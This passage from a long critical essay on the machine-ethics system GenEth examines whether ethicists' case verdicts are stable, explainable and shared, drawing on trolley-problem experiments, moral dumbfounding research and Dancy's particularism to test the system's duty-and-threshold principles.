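The project's ethicist agreed with the system on all 28 questions. Of the other four, two disagreed on three questions each, one on four and one on seven, so their individual agreement ranged from 75% to 89%. Together, these four agreed with the system on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing if each question offered only the dilemma's two actions.

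The Andersons stress that a majority agreed with the system on every question, and they take this as evidence of a consensus. On six questions, though, the majority depended on the project's own ethicist. The 17 disagreements were spread over 11 questions, with at most two of the five ethicists disagreeing on each, so two must have disagreed on six questions and one on the other five. Since the project's ethicist never disagreed, the four outside ethicists must have split two against two on those six questions.

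Treatment reconsideration was the most contested domain. The Andersons reply that an autonomous system is also least likely to operate there, because the decision is so sensitive. They find the agreement in the other three domains encouraging.

The repeated training cases make the 88% hard to interpret. A learned principle fits its training cases by construction, so an outside ethicist's answer to one of them shows only whether that ethicist agrees with the original verdict. The remaining 40% of the questions test whether the principle extends correctly to new cases, but the 88% combines both kinds.

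A question that is not a training case may still add little. In one of the two new driving questions, a driver who is alone sees a bale of hay in the lane and starts to brake. Unlike Case 4, the question mentioned no vehicle close behind. If the driver can stop in time, the two actions differ only on autonomy, which gives the same tuple as Case 1.

The other new driving question, about a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit, was more informative. Case 5, in which the driver greatly exceeded the limit, used degrees of +2 and −2, so +1 and −1 would be natural here. With those degrees, taking control has the tuple (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), and the principle supports taking control.

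The six training cases do not require that answer. Raising the speed bound in the fourth clause from 1 to 3 and lowering the one in the fifth from −1 to −3 gives a principle that still fits all six cases but leaves the mild speeder in control. The medication principle makes a similar distinction between small and large benefits, because its cases included both. The driving dialogue needed to include a case of mild speeding before the program learned the principle, rather than a question about mild speeding afterwards.

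Agreement on this question would not show that the features were complete. The question did not mention other drivers, so an ethicist might agree with the system about the mild speeder without considering whether others were going at the same speed. Agreement also would not show that the recorded features were the right ones. A duty to avoid handovers, with the same degrees as autonomy, would have given the same answers to all six driving questions taken from the training cases.

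The disagreements may be more useful for finding missing features. If an outside ethicist rejects the verdict in a training case, entering that judgment as a new case would produce a contradiction, and GenEth would prompt the user for what distinguishes the two cases. Anderson and Anderson instead propose improving the results by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features "more pointedly". That would help if the ethicists had misunderstood a question. But if an ethicist wanted to leave the mild speeder alone because slowing down would hold up the traffic behind, a question that drew attention only to speed and autonomy could raise the score while removing evidence of another relevant feature.

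## Can ethicists name the difference, and do they agree on it?

When two verdicts conflict, GenEth infers that the description of the cases leaves something out. That inference is sound only if the ethicist would give the same verdicts on another day. She must also be able to say what led her to those verdicts, and other ethicists must accept that it matters. Psychologists and philosophers have studied each of these conditions, though mostly not in relation to machines.

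### Order effects in ethicists' verdicts

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgments depend on the order in which they read the cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), they report that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. They then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. For *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

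Each person judged two versions of the trolley problem in random order. One was always Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. The other was either Push, in which someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Respondents rated the action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. The table gives the averages for philosophers and non-philosophers together.

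| Case | Average when read first | Average when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The order of the cases affected ratings of Switch the most. People who had just read about pushing or dropping someone judged Switch more harshly, enough to move its average rating across the neutral point. The share who rated Push and Switch the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push did. For Drop and Switch, the share was 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did. Because the order was random, these shifts imply that at least roughly a fifth of respondents would have judged differently whether the two actions were equally bad if they had read the cases in the other order.

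Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%. The difference between the two shifts was not statistically significant, so it does not show that order affects ethicists more than other philosophers, but there is no sign that specialising in ethics reduced the effect.

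Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found no sign that reflection reduced the effect of the order of the cases. They asked half the respondents to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These respondents took about twice as long as the rest. About 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the experiment, but order shifted their answers no less than those of the other philosophers.

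This last result raises a difficulty for GenEth, because the Andersons rely on cases about which ethicists have clear intuitions, and an ethicist's belief that her view is settled is poor evidence that it is. Whether a view is stable may depend more on the case, since ratings of Push moved by only 0.3 points and ratings of Switch by a full point. A project could give each proposed training case to several ethicists at different places in a sequence and keep the cases whose verdicts stay the same.

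Wording can matter even more than order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked respondents to choose between two programmes for dealing with disasters expected to kill hundreds of people. In one scenario, a disease threatened 800 people. The first programme would save 200 of them, and the second had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Other respondents read the same options described in terms of deaths. In the first such scenario they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths, compared with 32% when they read about lives saved.

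Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five such effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all five scenarios together, the manipulation affected both groups, and the difference in effect size was not statistically significant. When each scenario was judged separately by a strict standard, only the contrast between saving and dying in a gamble of this kind affected the philosophers. Laypeople also responded to the wording of a simpler case, in which a man could divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Wiegmann conceded in the discussion below the article that this second effect would not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even if philosophers do have an advantage there, Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted without experiments which cases it would cover.

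Learning might explain why the order of cases affects people's judgments, but it can't explain any difference that remains after they have read every case, because by then they all have the same information. Reading Push first might remind a philosopher of a consideration that also applies to Switch, and GenEth depends on new cases having this effect.

In the 2012 experiment, the order in which philosophers read the cases affected whether they afterwards endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch before Push, and 46% if they had read Push first. When the experimenters also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, endorsement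 ranged from 28% to 70%. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics, it ranged from 29% to 62%.

The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this result. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine at almost the same rate in either order, 59% in one and 62% in the other. The evidence of instability is therefore stronger for verdicts on cases than for principles, and some of the instability in verdicts could still reflect learning.

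### How an unstable verdict could produce a false feature

Suppose an ethicist using GenEth has recorded two duties, to save lives and to avoid killing. She enters Switch and prefers diverting the boxcar, which gives the difference tuple (2, −2). A week later, just after discussing Push with her students, she enters a similar case about a runaway tram. This time she prefers not to divert it, so the tuple is (−2, 2) and GenEth reports a contradiction.

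The discussion changed her verdict, but GenEth prompts her to say how the cases differ. She finds that the person on the sidetrack was a railway worker in the first case and a passer-by in the second, and adds a duty to protect passers-by. In the second case, leaving the tram alone gets +1 on this duty and diverting it gets −1. The tuples become (2, −2, 0) and (−2, 2, 2), and the contradiction disappears.

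Any principle that fits both cases must now require sacrificing the worker and sparing the passer-by. The ethicist may sincerely believe that this distinction was her reason, and it sounds more respectable than an arbitrary feature such as the day of the week, but it played no part in either verdict.

The order of the cases can also prevent a discovery. If an ethicist enters Push first and rejects pushing, the tuple is (−2, 2). If that leads her to reject diverting the boxcar in Switch as well, the second tuple is the same, so GenEth finds no contradiction and doesn't ask her for a new feature. If she had started with Switch and preferred diverting, her judgment in Push would have contradicted it, and she might have answered that pushing uses a person's death as a means. The experiments asked how good or bad an action was, which is not quite the same as asking which of two actions is preferable.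 Still, they make it plausible that the order in which an ethicist enters cases could determine whether GenEth adds a feature.

When two descriptions of a case differ only in framing, there may be no difference for ethicists to find. If one ethicist describes the disease case in terms of lives saved and another in terms of deaths, and each gives the majority verdict for that wording, their verdicts would conflict even though the outcomes are the same. One possible defence, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman attribute to a 2014 article by Mandel, is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The two descriptions would then state different facts, and a careful ethicist could record the difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this because the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario, but answers there moved towards those for the opposite wording.

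Asking the ethicist to re-examine both cases may not be enough to prevent such errors, because the people in these experiments also judged their second case with the first fresh in mind. A better precaution would be to show both cases to colleagues who do not know about the conflict, with half seeing them in one order and half in the other. If the conflict appears in only one order, the ethicist should not add a feature to explain it.

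### Moral dumbfounding and its critics

GenEth cannot use even a stable verdict if the ethicist cannot explain it. The best-known evidence that people often cannot explain their moral judgments comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) named the phenomenon in which people hold on to a moral judgment although they can find no reason for it.

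In their most famous story, a brother and sister on holiday, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged anyone who condemned them. If a person mentioned birth defects, the interviewer brought up the contraception, and if a person mentioned emotional damage, the interviewer replied that none had occurred. The share of participants who thought the siblings' behaviour was acceptable rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. Many of the others said they could not explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. Haidt concluded that people reach the verdict through a flash of revulsion and search for reasons afterwards.

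If most moral judgments worked like this, GenEth would be asking ethicists for something they do not have. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, dispute the interpretation. They argue that participants did have a reason, because they doubted the story's claim that sex between siblings would leave the relationship unharmed. The interviewer's assurance did not remove this doubt, but made it awkward to repeat. Other participants may have condemned incest on grounds that do not depend on harm, such as a rule against it or what it shows about a person's character.

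Royzman and colleagues tested this in three studies. When asked how believable the story was, participants tended not to accept that the siblings' actions were harmless. In another study, the researchers could manoeuvre participants into showing all the usual signs of dumbfounding, even when the participants had reasons that the counterarguments did not address. These participants later retracted their admissions that they had no reasons. After the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs about harm and their moral standards, the estimated number who were truly dumbfounded fell to about zero.

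An ethicist using GenEth could end up in the same position without an interviewer. Suppose a case description says that skipping a dose did no harm, so she records no difference on harm. If she still judges the case as if harm were likely, her preferred action may have no recorded advantage. GenEth would then prompt her for a new feature, although the missing consideration is a risk of harm, which she could record under an existing duty.

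The dispute over dumbfounding is not settled. *Reasons or Rationalisations* describes a study that tested whether people who appeal to harm apply that reason consistently across contexts. Few participants consistently applied, articulated and endorsed harm-based reasons, and the researchers again found evidence of dumbfounding. This result is a warning against accepting the first reason someone offers. But on Ross's view, inconsistency across contexts is weaker evidence than it seems, because harm can count against two actions and be outweighed in only one of them. A better test would compare cases that differ only in harm.

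These studies suggest that people will usually have an answer to GenEth's question. GenEth also puts less pressure on them than Haidt's interviewer did, because it never challenges their answers. The greater danger is that it accepts an answer that does not explain the verdict.

### The reason given and the reason at work

The trolley experiments show how the reason people give for a verdict can differ from the one that produces it. Push and Drop both use a person's death to save five, so the doctrine of double effect treats them alike, but only Push involves physical contact. On average, respondents rated Push 0.8 points worse than Drop, and Drop 0.8 points worse than Switch. Physical contact therefore seems to have influenced their ratings, in addition to whatever distinguishes Drop from Switch.

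Contact also influenced which principle people accepted. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had judged Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 50% of those who had judged Drop. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted this. They think people saw a larger moral difference between Push and Switch than between Drop and Switch, and used the doctrine to justify it, even though contact is irrelevant to the doctrine. The corresponding figures for philosophers were 63% and 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

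Philosophers did shift on a principle about harming someone face to face. After Drop, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several others was morally better than doing so less personally. After Push, only 22% did. Non-philosophers showed no detectable shift. This fits the authors' earlier finding that philosophers are more likely than other people to adjust their principles to match the cases they have just judged.

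The table shows why this matters for a feature that an ethicist names in answer to a prompt.

| Case | Death is the means | Physical contact |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No |
| Drop | Yes | No |
| Push | Yes | Yes |

If the ethicist enters only Switch and Push, either feature resolves the contradiction. She may name the use of a death as a means because she knows the doctrine, even though her judgement was based on contact. Entering Drop would expose the mistake, because Drop has the same tuple as Push on the feature she named, and the principle would therefore oppose pulling the lever. If she favours pulling it, GenEth will report another contradiction and she will have a second chance to mention contact.

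A researcher could also look for the features that affect verdicts without asking anyone for reasons. The researcher would vary several features independently across many cases and see which ones predict the verdicts. This requires far more cases than the four or six in GenEth's published dialogues.

Schwitzgebel interprets the 2012 results more harshly. He suggests that philosophers use their skill less to apply principles consistently than to choose principles that justify judgments they have already made. In a comment on his post, Jeremy Pierce objected that this treats a proper method as a fallacy. Someone who thinks that moral knowledge begins with particular cases should judge the cases first and then look for the underlying principle.

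Pierce's description also fits GenEth, which is designed to work from verdicts to principles. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found after the fact may well be true, but he worried that the judgments behind it varied with factors the philosophers themselves would not endorse. His distinction seems right. Working backwards from verdicts is a reasonable way to find a feature, but the feature then needs testing on verdicts that were not used to find it.

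### Why the Andersons expect consensus

In their 2009 article, Anderson and Anderson consider what would happen if ethicists disagreed. They note that most ethicists reject relativism, the view that ethical dilemmas have no single correct answers. They say relativists concentrate on unresolved issues such as abortion and overlook the agreement people have reached on other issues, such as that slavery is wrong.

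Two ethicists can both reject relativism, believing that there is one right answer, and still disagree about what it is. The example of slavery shows that agreement can grow, but a program that learned from respected opinion in a slave-owning society would have learned to defend slavery.

The more practical part of their answer is to choose domains where ethicists are likely to agree. They began with medical ethics partly because doctors, nurses and hospital boards needed answers, and long discussion of specific cases had produced more agreement there than in other fields. They also think ethicists are likely to agree on how machines should treat us. One reason to hope so is that a machine has no family, career or comfort to protect, so disputes about how much an agent may favour itself do not arise.

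Ethicists also disagree about other points, even in simple cases. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying an overseer when a patient refuses comfort medicine violates the patient's autonomy, and Lucas and Comstock do not treat autonomy as a separate duty. In the Andersons' own test, outside ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, although medical ethics was supposed to be the field with the most agreement.

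The Andersons' second reply is that their framework could help to resolve a dispute, or at least reveal what it is about. Two ethicists who describe the same case in GenEth's terms can compare their entries:

| What the two ethicists record | What they disagree about |
|---|---|
| One includes a feature that the other leaves out | Which features matter |
| The same features with different degrees | How strongly the actions satisfy or violate a duty |
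| The same features and degrees with opposite verdicts | Which duty takes priority, or something that neither has recorded |

This is an advantage over an argument in which each side just insists on its verdict. Hooker and Kim's objection, for instance, becomes a dispute about one number, the degree to which notifying violates autonomy.

The comparison is less helpful in the last row, where two ethicists give opposite verdicts on a single case. They may have noticed different things or may rank the duties differently, and the numbers are the same either way. If a project entered both verdicts, GenEth would prompt for a distinguishing feature even though there was only one case.

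Ethicists can also disagree in ways their verdicts don't show. Two of them might both want to notify the overseer about the silent patient, but for different reasons.

Anderson and Anderson say that we should probably not let machines act when there is no consensus. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose, and that not choosing is itself a choice. This is true in GenEth's dilemmas, where leaving the driver in control or not notifying the overseer is one of the two options.

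The Andersons' proposal makes more sense as a rule about deployment. People would decide in advance which activities to give to machines, and would leave out those on which ethicists disagree, even if that made the machines less useful. This answers Hooker and Kim for dilemmas that people have foreseen. But an approved activity can still produce an unexpected dilemma, and the machine then needs a default. The obvious default is to refer the decision to a human, but this fails in the medication case, where ethicists may disagree about whether to involve the overseer at all.

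### The objection to relying on intuition

Hooker and Kim's more basic complaint is that machine ethics should not rest on intuitions at all. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments show it can be influenced by irrelevant features of a situation. They add that professionals' intuitions are not significantly different from other people's. In a footnote, they admit that the review they cite for this studied whether ethicists' behaviour matched their beliefs, not ethicists' intuitions directly. The experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman are much better evidence for this claim about professionals.

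The Andersons maintain that long, deep thought about ethics produces expertise. Most philosophers seem to agree. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They disagree about what that expertise consists of. Their confidence does not show that their verdicts are reliable, especially since philosophers who thought their opinions were stable had opinions no more stable than those of other philosophers.

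Hooker and Kim also see an inconsistency in the Andersons' project: a major reason for building autonomous vehicles is to reduce human error, so it seems odd to base the vehicles' ethics on fallible human judgment. This objection is weaker, because an ethicist considering a case at her desk does not make a tired driver's mistakes, and a machine could apply her verdict every time. However, the machine would apply a mistaken verdict just as reliably.

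Their alternative is to derive rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons. Suppose someone steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install better security and he could no longer get away with it. He cannot consistently act on his reasons while assuming that everyone else does the same, so the theft is wrong, and this conclusion does not rely on any intuition about theft.

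The method still requires people to identify the agent's reasons correctly. In another of Hooker and Kim's examples, an ambulance driver uses his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. Few drivers are in that situation, so this narrow reason passes the test. But Hooker and Kim say his real reason is probably that he must be on time for something important, and that reason fails because the city would soon stop drivers from misusing their sirens.

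### Does GenEth only imitate opinion?

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, extend the criticism to any system that learns values from human examples. They start from the premise that one cannot derive what people ought to do from what they do or think. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, began to repeat users' racist and misogynistic remarks. Kim and colleagues mention the Andersons' work when they consider training on the opinions of professional moral philosophers instead, but they reply that research has found frequent bias in those opinions too. They conclude that judging the training data requires independently justified principles, and that learning those principles from similar data would be circular.

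Unlike Tay, GenEth takes as input claims that one action is ethically preferable, not records of what people usually do. An argument from such claims to a principle has moral premises as well as a moral conclusion, so it does not by itself derive an "ought" from an "is". That problem arises earlier, if someone defends one of the input claims merely by saying that an ethicist accepts it, or that most do. The Andersons come close to this when they treat majority agreement with the system as evidence that its principles are right.

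GenEth also has the ethicist re-examine conflicting verdicts, whereas a majority-vote system would adopt the more common one. But this protects only against inconsistency. If a profession always gave too little weight to the wishes of psychiatric patients, its verdicts could be perfectly consistent, and GenEth would learn the prejudice without prompting the ethicist to re-examine any of them.

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid that might catch such a prejudice. Ethical principles would determine what must be true for an action to be permissible, and observation would establish whether it is true. One could similarly test each clause GenEth learns against independent principles before a machine used it. The clauses are short and readable enough for this, although philosophers disagree about those principles too.

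### Agreement about what counts

Ross claimed that the prima facie duties are self-evident, but not that verdicts on particular cases are. GenEth needs both kinds of judgment, because verdicts trigger its question and ethicists answer that question by judging what matters. Most of the experiments on order and framing concern verdicts.

*Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh, 2021) describes 2018 experiments in which the philosopher James Andow tested judgments about what matters morally. Participants read trolley cases and said whether they agreed with certain statements, for example that a bystander's death "counts against" pushing him. Changing the order of the cases, or switching between "you" and a named person, had at most a slight effect on their answers. In one experiment, only 72% agreed with the statement about the bystander's death. Dabbagh suspected that some of the others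 had taken it to mean that pushing was wrong overall. He repeated two of the experiments with added wording to prevent that misreading, and agreement rose to about 90%. About the same share correctly answered a simple puzzle about which of three people was shortest.

The best-supported assumption behind GenEth's question is the modest one that people largely accept the same considerations as relevant once someone has stated them clearly. The least supported is that the feature an ethicist names is the one that led to her judgment. Even the evidence for agreement is limited, because few considerations are more obvious than an innocent person's death. The participants also only had to recognise that consideration, whereas GenEth's user has to come up with the feature herself.

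Dabbagh's format would suit a less obvious feature such as interaction. Other ethicists could say whether a patient's failure to respond is a reason to notify the overseer, separately from whether the system should notify. If most of them said no, the feature would need another defence, even if they all agreed with the original verdict.

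## Can every morally relevant difference be written as a duty?

GenEth's prompt for a new feature relies on the premise that ethically identical cases must get the same verdict. Anderson and Anderson share this premise with most moral philosophers, but it guarantees only that two cases with opposite verdicts differ in some ethically relevant way. To record that difference as a duty, the ethicist has to find a quantity that is greater for one action than for the other, and more of that quantity must always be better or always be worse.

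### Why there must be a difference

The modern form of the premise comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who discussed it in 1952. If someone said that one act was right and another wrong, although the two were alike in every other way, we would suspect that he was confused or misusing the words. Hare's principle of universalizability requires anyone who calls an action wrong to say the same of any action just like it. The corresponding claim about actions themselves, called supervenience, is that two actions cannot differ morally without differing in some other way.

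The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second embezzlement with the same amount, method, customer trust and all the same consequences could not be right. The philosopher James Klagge stated a version of supervenience that applies to judgments. It holds that anyone who treats circumstances as ethically different while believing them to be otherwise identical makes a mistake. This version is the closest to GenEth's contradiction check, which also compares judgments.

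Supervenience alone is too weak to justify GenEth's prompt. Two real cases always differ in something, if only the date, so opposite verdicts on them never violate supervenience. GenEth compares recorded descriptions of cases, and its prompt makes sense only if we also assume that some difference between the cases explains why the verdicts differ. Even philosophers who believe in moral principles agree that supervenience does not provide such an explanation. It implies that every exact duplicate of the embezzlement is wrong, but a rule about exact duplicates would list countless irrelevant facts without identifying the ones that made the act wrong.

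### Reasons that change direction

GenEth assumes that an explanation exists and that each feature has a single duty, either to maximise it or to minimise it. Ross made a similar assumption when he held that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an action, even if something else outweighs it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects this assumption. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on principles. His main argument for it is holism about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of one action may count against another or be irrelevant to it.

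Dancy read Hare's universalizability as implying that a feature that counts for an action in one case never counts against it in another, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that this reading is disputed. Universalizability and this claim about reasons are separate in any case, because a holist can agree that exact duplicates deserve the same verdict while denying that a feature always has the same effect in cases that differ.

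A seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), collects examples from Dancy's books. Giving someone pleasure usually counts in an action's favour, but when Little Joe squishes worms for fun, his pleasure is a reason against it. Causing pain usually counts against an action, but if every right action pained Satan, his pain would be no reason to avoid them. Having borrowed a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but not if you had stolen it from the library.

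Dancy also argues that non-moral reasons behave this way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who knows he has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons should work differently. The handout questions whether philosophers agree about reasons for belief as widely as he supposes, since one could say that the real reason to believe something is red is that it looks red and one's eyesight is normal.

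### Cruel pleasure in GenEth's numbers

Suppose an ethicist has recorded only a duty to maximise pleasure. In her first case, a girl can feed some ducks, which she would enjoy, or walk past them, and the verdict is to feed them. Feeding gets +1 and walking past gets −1, so the difference tuple is (2). In the second case, Joe can squish some worms, which he would enjoy, or leave them alone, and the verdict is to leave them alone. The preferred action now scores 2 lower than the alternative, so the tuple is (−2). The second case fails the plausibility check and contradicts the first.

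The ethicist adds a duty to minimise cruelty. Leaving the worms alone gets +1 on it and squishing them gets −1, while the two actions in the duck case are equal. The tuples become (2, 0) and (−2, 2), and this principle fits both, where each Δ is the action's lead on the duty concerned:

Δcruelty ≥ 1

or (Δpleasure ≥ −1 and Δcruelty ≥ −1)

Both verdicts are now correct. But Joe's pleasure still has a degree of +1 in favour of squishing, as if it were a small good that cruelty outweighed, whereas on Dancy's view this pleasure isn't a good at all.

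That disagreement affects a verdict when both actions are equally cruel. Suppose Joe will squish the worms either way, but can do it in a way he would enjoy or one he would not. If the ethicist records both as equally cruel, the enjoyable way has the tuple (2, 0), the same as feeding the ducks. Every principle that fits the duck case must therefore rank the enjoyable way higher. An ethicist who agrees with Dancy would prefer the other way, and GenEth would report another contradiction.

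She can repair the principle in at least two ways. First, she can say that enjoying the act makes it crueller and widen the range of cruelty, so that the joyless way scores −1 and the enjoyable way −2. The tuple for the joyless way is then (−2, 1), and the principle works again once the cruelty bound in its second clause rises from −1 to 0. Second, she can divide pleasure into two features, with a duty to maximise innocent pleasure and a duty to minimise pleasure in another creature's suffering. Joe's pleasure then counts against squishing, as Dancy says it does. But each new feature still has a fixed direction, and Dancy denies that reasons need one.

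### How generalists reply to Dancy

Dividing pleasure in two is a standard reply by generalists, who think morality is best understood through principles. They say Dancy has given only part of each reason. The full reason to return the book is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner, and the full reason to keep a promise is that you made it freely. Described in full, these reasons always count in favor of the act.

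Dancy objects that if the description has to include every condition on which the reason depends, it will grow to include nearly every fact about the case. According to the handout, this is doubtful, because it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of his examples. If that is right, a short list of features could be enough for a program like GenEth. But even a finite description may be so specific that the reason it describes seldom occurs twice. A duty to minimise "pleasure in squishing worms in the rain" would restore the verdict about Joe but settle almost no other cases. The ethicist needs a feature that is specific enough that it always counts the same way, for or against an action, but still general enough to cover new cases.

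Some of Dancy's examples need a different reply. For instance, having done something before can be a reason to do it again or to do something else. One natural answer is that the effects of repetition, such as practice or boredom, matter rather than the repetition itself.

A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain can reject Dancy's judgment about Joe and hold that the +1 on pleasure was correct. He would say that Joe's enjoyment is good as far as it goes, and that we resist saying so because we confuse our assessment of the act with our dislike of the boy.

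Other philosophers hold that a reason counts for or against an action only by default. Mark Lance and Margaret Little argue that a generalisation such as "lying is wrong" holds in privileged or normal conditions but can fail elsewhere, for instance in a game where deception is part of the fun. GenEth has no such defaults. Once the ethicist confirms a duty to maximise a feature, GenEth treats more of that feature as better in every case in the domain. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, favour logics in which a rule can include a condition that is assumed to hold unless there is evidence against it. In such a logic, one could write that pleasure favours an action unless the action is cruel.

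GenEth doesn't need generalism to be true of all ethics. Holism claims only that any reason could work differently in some possible case, so it allows that some considerations may in fact always count the same way. Weak particularism, which Garrett Cullity discusses in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, goes further and holds that some considerations always count the same way while others don't. A program for medication reminders needs only features that always count the same way in that domain. Harm to the patient is a good candidate, and pleasure in somebody else's pain is unlikely to come up.

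### What lower bounds and differences cannot express

GenEth's clauses can express thresholds and combinations of duties. But they set only lower bounds, so they cannot represent cases where having more of a maximised feature counts against an action.

For example, an ethicist might prefer one reminder to none, and one to three. Preferring one to three fails the plausibility check under a duty to maximise reminders, and preferring one to none fails it under a duty to minimise them. As with repetition, the number of reminders matters only through its effects, so the remedy is to record those effects instead. One reminder is better than none at preventing a missed dose, and better than three at sparing the patient annoyance.

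A less obvious limit is that GenEth subtracts one action's degrees from the other's, so a feature that both actions have to the same degree disappears. Suppose a man has promised to lend a neighbour his car, which will be inconvenient. If he promised freely, the verdict is to lend it, and the tuple for promise-keeping and convenience is (2, −2). If the neighbour extracted the promise by threats, the verdict is to refuse, and the tuple is (−2, 2). The ethicist correctly answers that the cases differ because one promise was made under duress. But the duress is in the past, so it is the same whether the man lends the car or refuses. Both actions get the same degree for it, the difference is 0, and the contradiction remains.

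Anderson and Anderson describe a missing qualitative difference as "a feature that appears in one but not in the other case". Duress fits that description exactly, but the ethicist still has to turn it into something on which the two actions differ, or use it to change another degree. She could decide that a coerced promise gives no reason to keep it and score both actions 0 on promise-keeping. The second tuple then becomes (0, 2), and a principle can fit both cases.

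The patient's silence in the medication dialogue posed the same problem, since he is silent whether or not the system notifies the overseer. The duty to maximise interaction accounted for his silence because the two actions satisfy or violate that duty to different degrees.

Dancy has names for several of the ways in which one fact can affect the reason that another provides. The handout adds "flippers", which reverse a reason. An ethicist could record each of them in GenEth, but not as a separate duty:

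| Effect on a reason | Example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Intensifier: makes it stronger | Nobody else is around to help a person in trouble | Raise the degree for helping |
| Attenuator: makes it weaker | Several other people are already helping | Lower the degree for helping |
| Enabler: allows it to count | The audience will appreciate a funny remark | Give the remark credit for humour only with such an audience |
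| Disabler: stops it from counting | The promise was made under duress | Score both actions 0 on promise-keeping |
| Flipper: reverses it | The pleasure comes from cruelty | Record cruel pleasure as a different feature, to minimise |

GenEth can therefore reproduce a holist's verdicts, as long as somebody takes the context into account before entering the numbers. The learned principle will not contain the ethicist's knowledge of how context matters, so a machine that acts on it will need another way to account for threats cancelling promises.

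Adding upper bounds to the clauses would not fix this, because Joe's enjoyable way of squishing the worms and the girl's feeding of the ducks had the same tuple, (2, 0). No rule that uses only the differences can distinguish them. The rule would also need the degrees of the individual actions, which show that both of Joe's options are cruel.

A neural network can avoid the restriction if it receives a full description of each action, because it can learn that the same motive counts for an action in some circumstances and against it in others. Anderson and Anderson cite an early attempt to apply neural networks to moral cases, Marcello Guarini's 2006 article "Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases". Guarini's network classified acts of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on their motives and consequences. The Andersons instead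 want a "distilled core" of ethical decision-making, made up of features and the principles that relate them. GenEth provides such principles, but it requires each feature to be defined in advance as always counting for an action or always counting against it.

### Relations between people

Fairness is a good test of whether a list of features is enough, because it depends on how one person's share compares with another's. Suppose a care robot has two hours to divide between two residents, Anna and Ben, who need equal help. The ethicist prefers giving them one hour each to giving both hours to Anna, and also to giving both hours to Ben. If GenEth has one duty to help Anna and another to help Ben, with hours as degrees, the tuples for these verdicts are (1 − 2, 1 − 0) = (−1, 1) and (1 − 0, 1 − 2) = (1, −1). Each tuple is the negative of the other, so no principle can fit both of these ordinary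 verdicts.

A duty to maximise fairness solves the immediate problem. If an equal division scores +1 on fairness and an unequal one −1, the tuples become (−1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 2), and both satisfy the clause Δfairness ≥ 1. But somebody has to calculate the fairness score by comparing the two shares. If Anna needed far more help than Ben, two hours for her might be the fair division, and the score would have to change even though the hours had not. Whether fairness means equal time or time according to need is a moral question, but whoever assigns the scores would settle it, and the learned principle would not show their answer.

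If the robot has promised to sit with Anna, then Anna, but not Ben, can release it from the promise. A list that records only whether there is a promise and whether somebody has waived it doesn't distinguish a waiver from Ben from one from Anna. The ethicist could add a ready-made feature, "breaks a promise that the promisee has not waived". Or she could add separate duties for promises to Anna and to Ben, but those would not cover the next resident. A rule with variables could cover every resident by requiring that the person who waives the promise be the person to whom the robot made it.

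Inductive logic programming can learn rules of that kind. Dyoub and colleagues list the ability to learn "complex relational theories" among its main advantages over statistical methods that describe each object by a set of features. GenEth uses inductive logic programming but lacks this advantage because it describes every action by a list of numbers.

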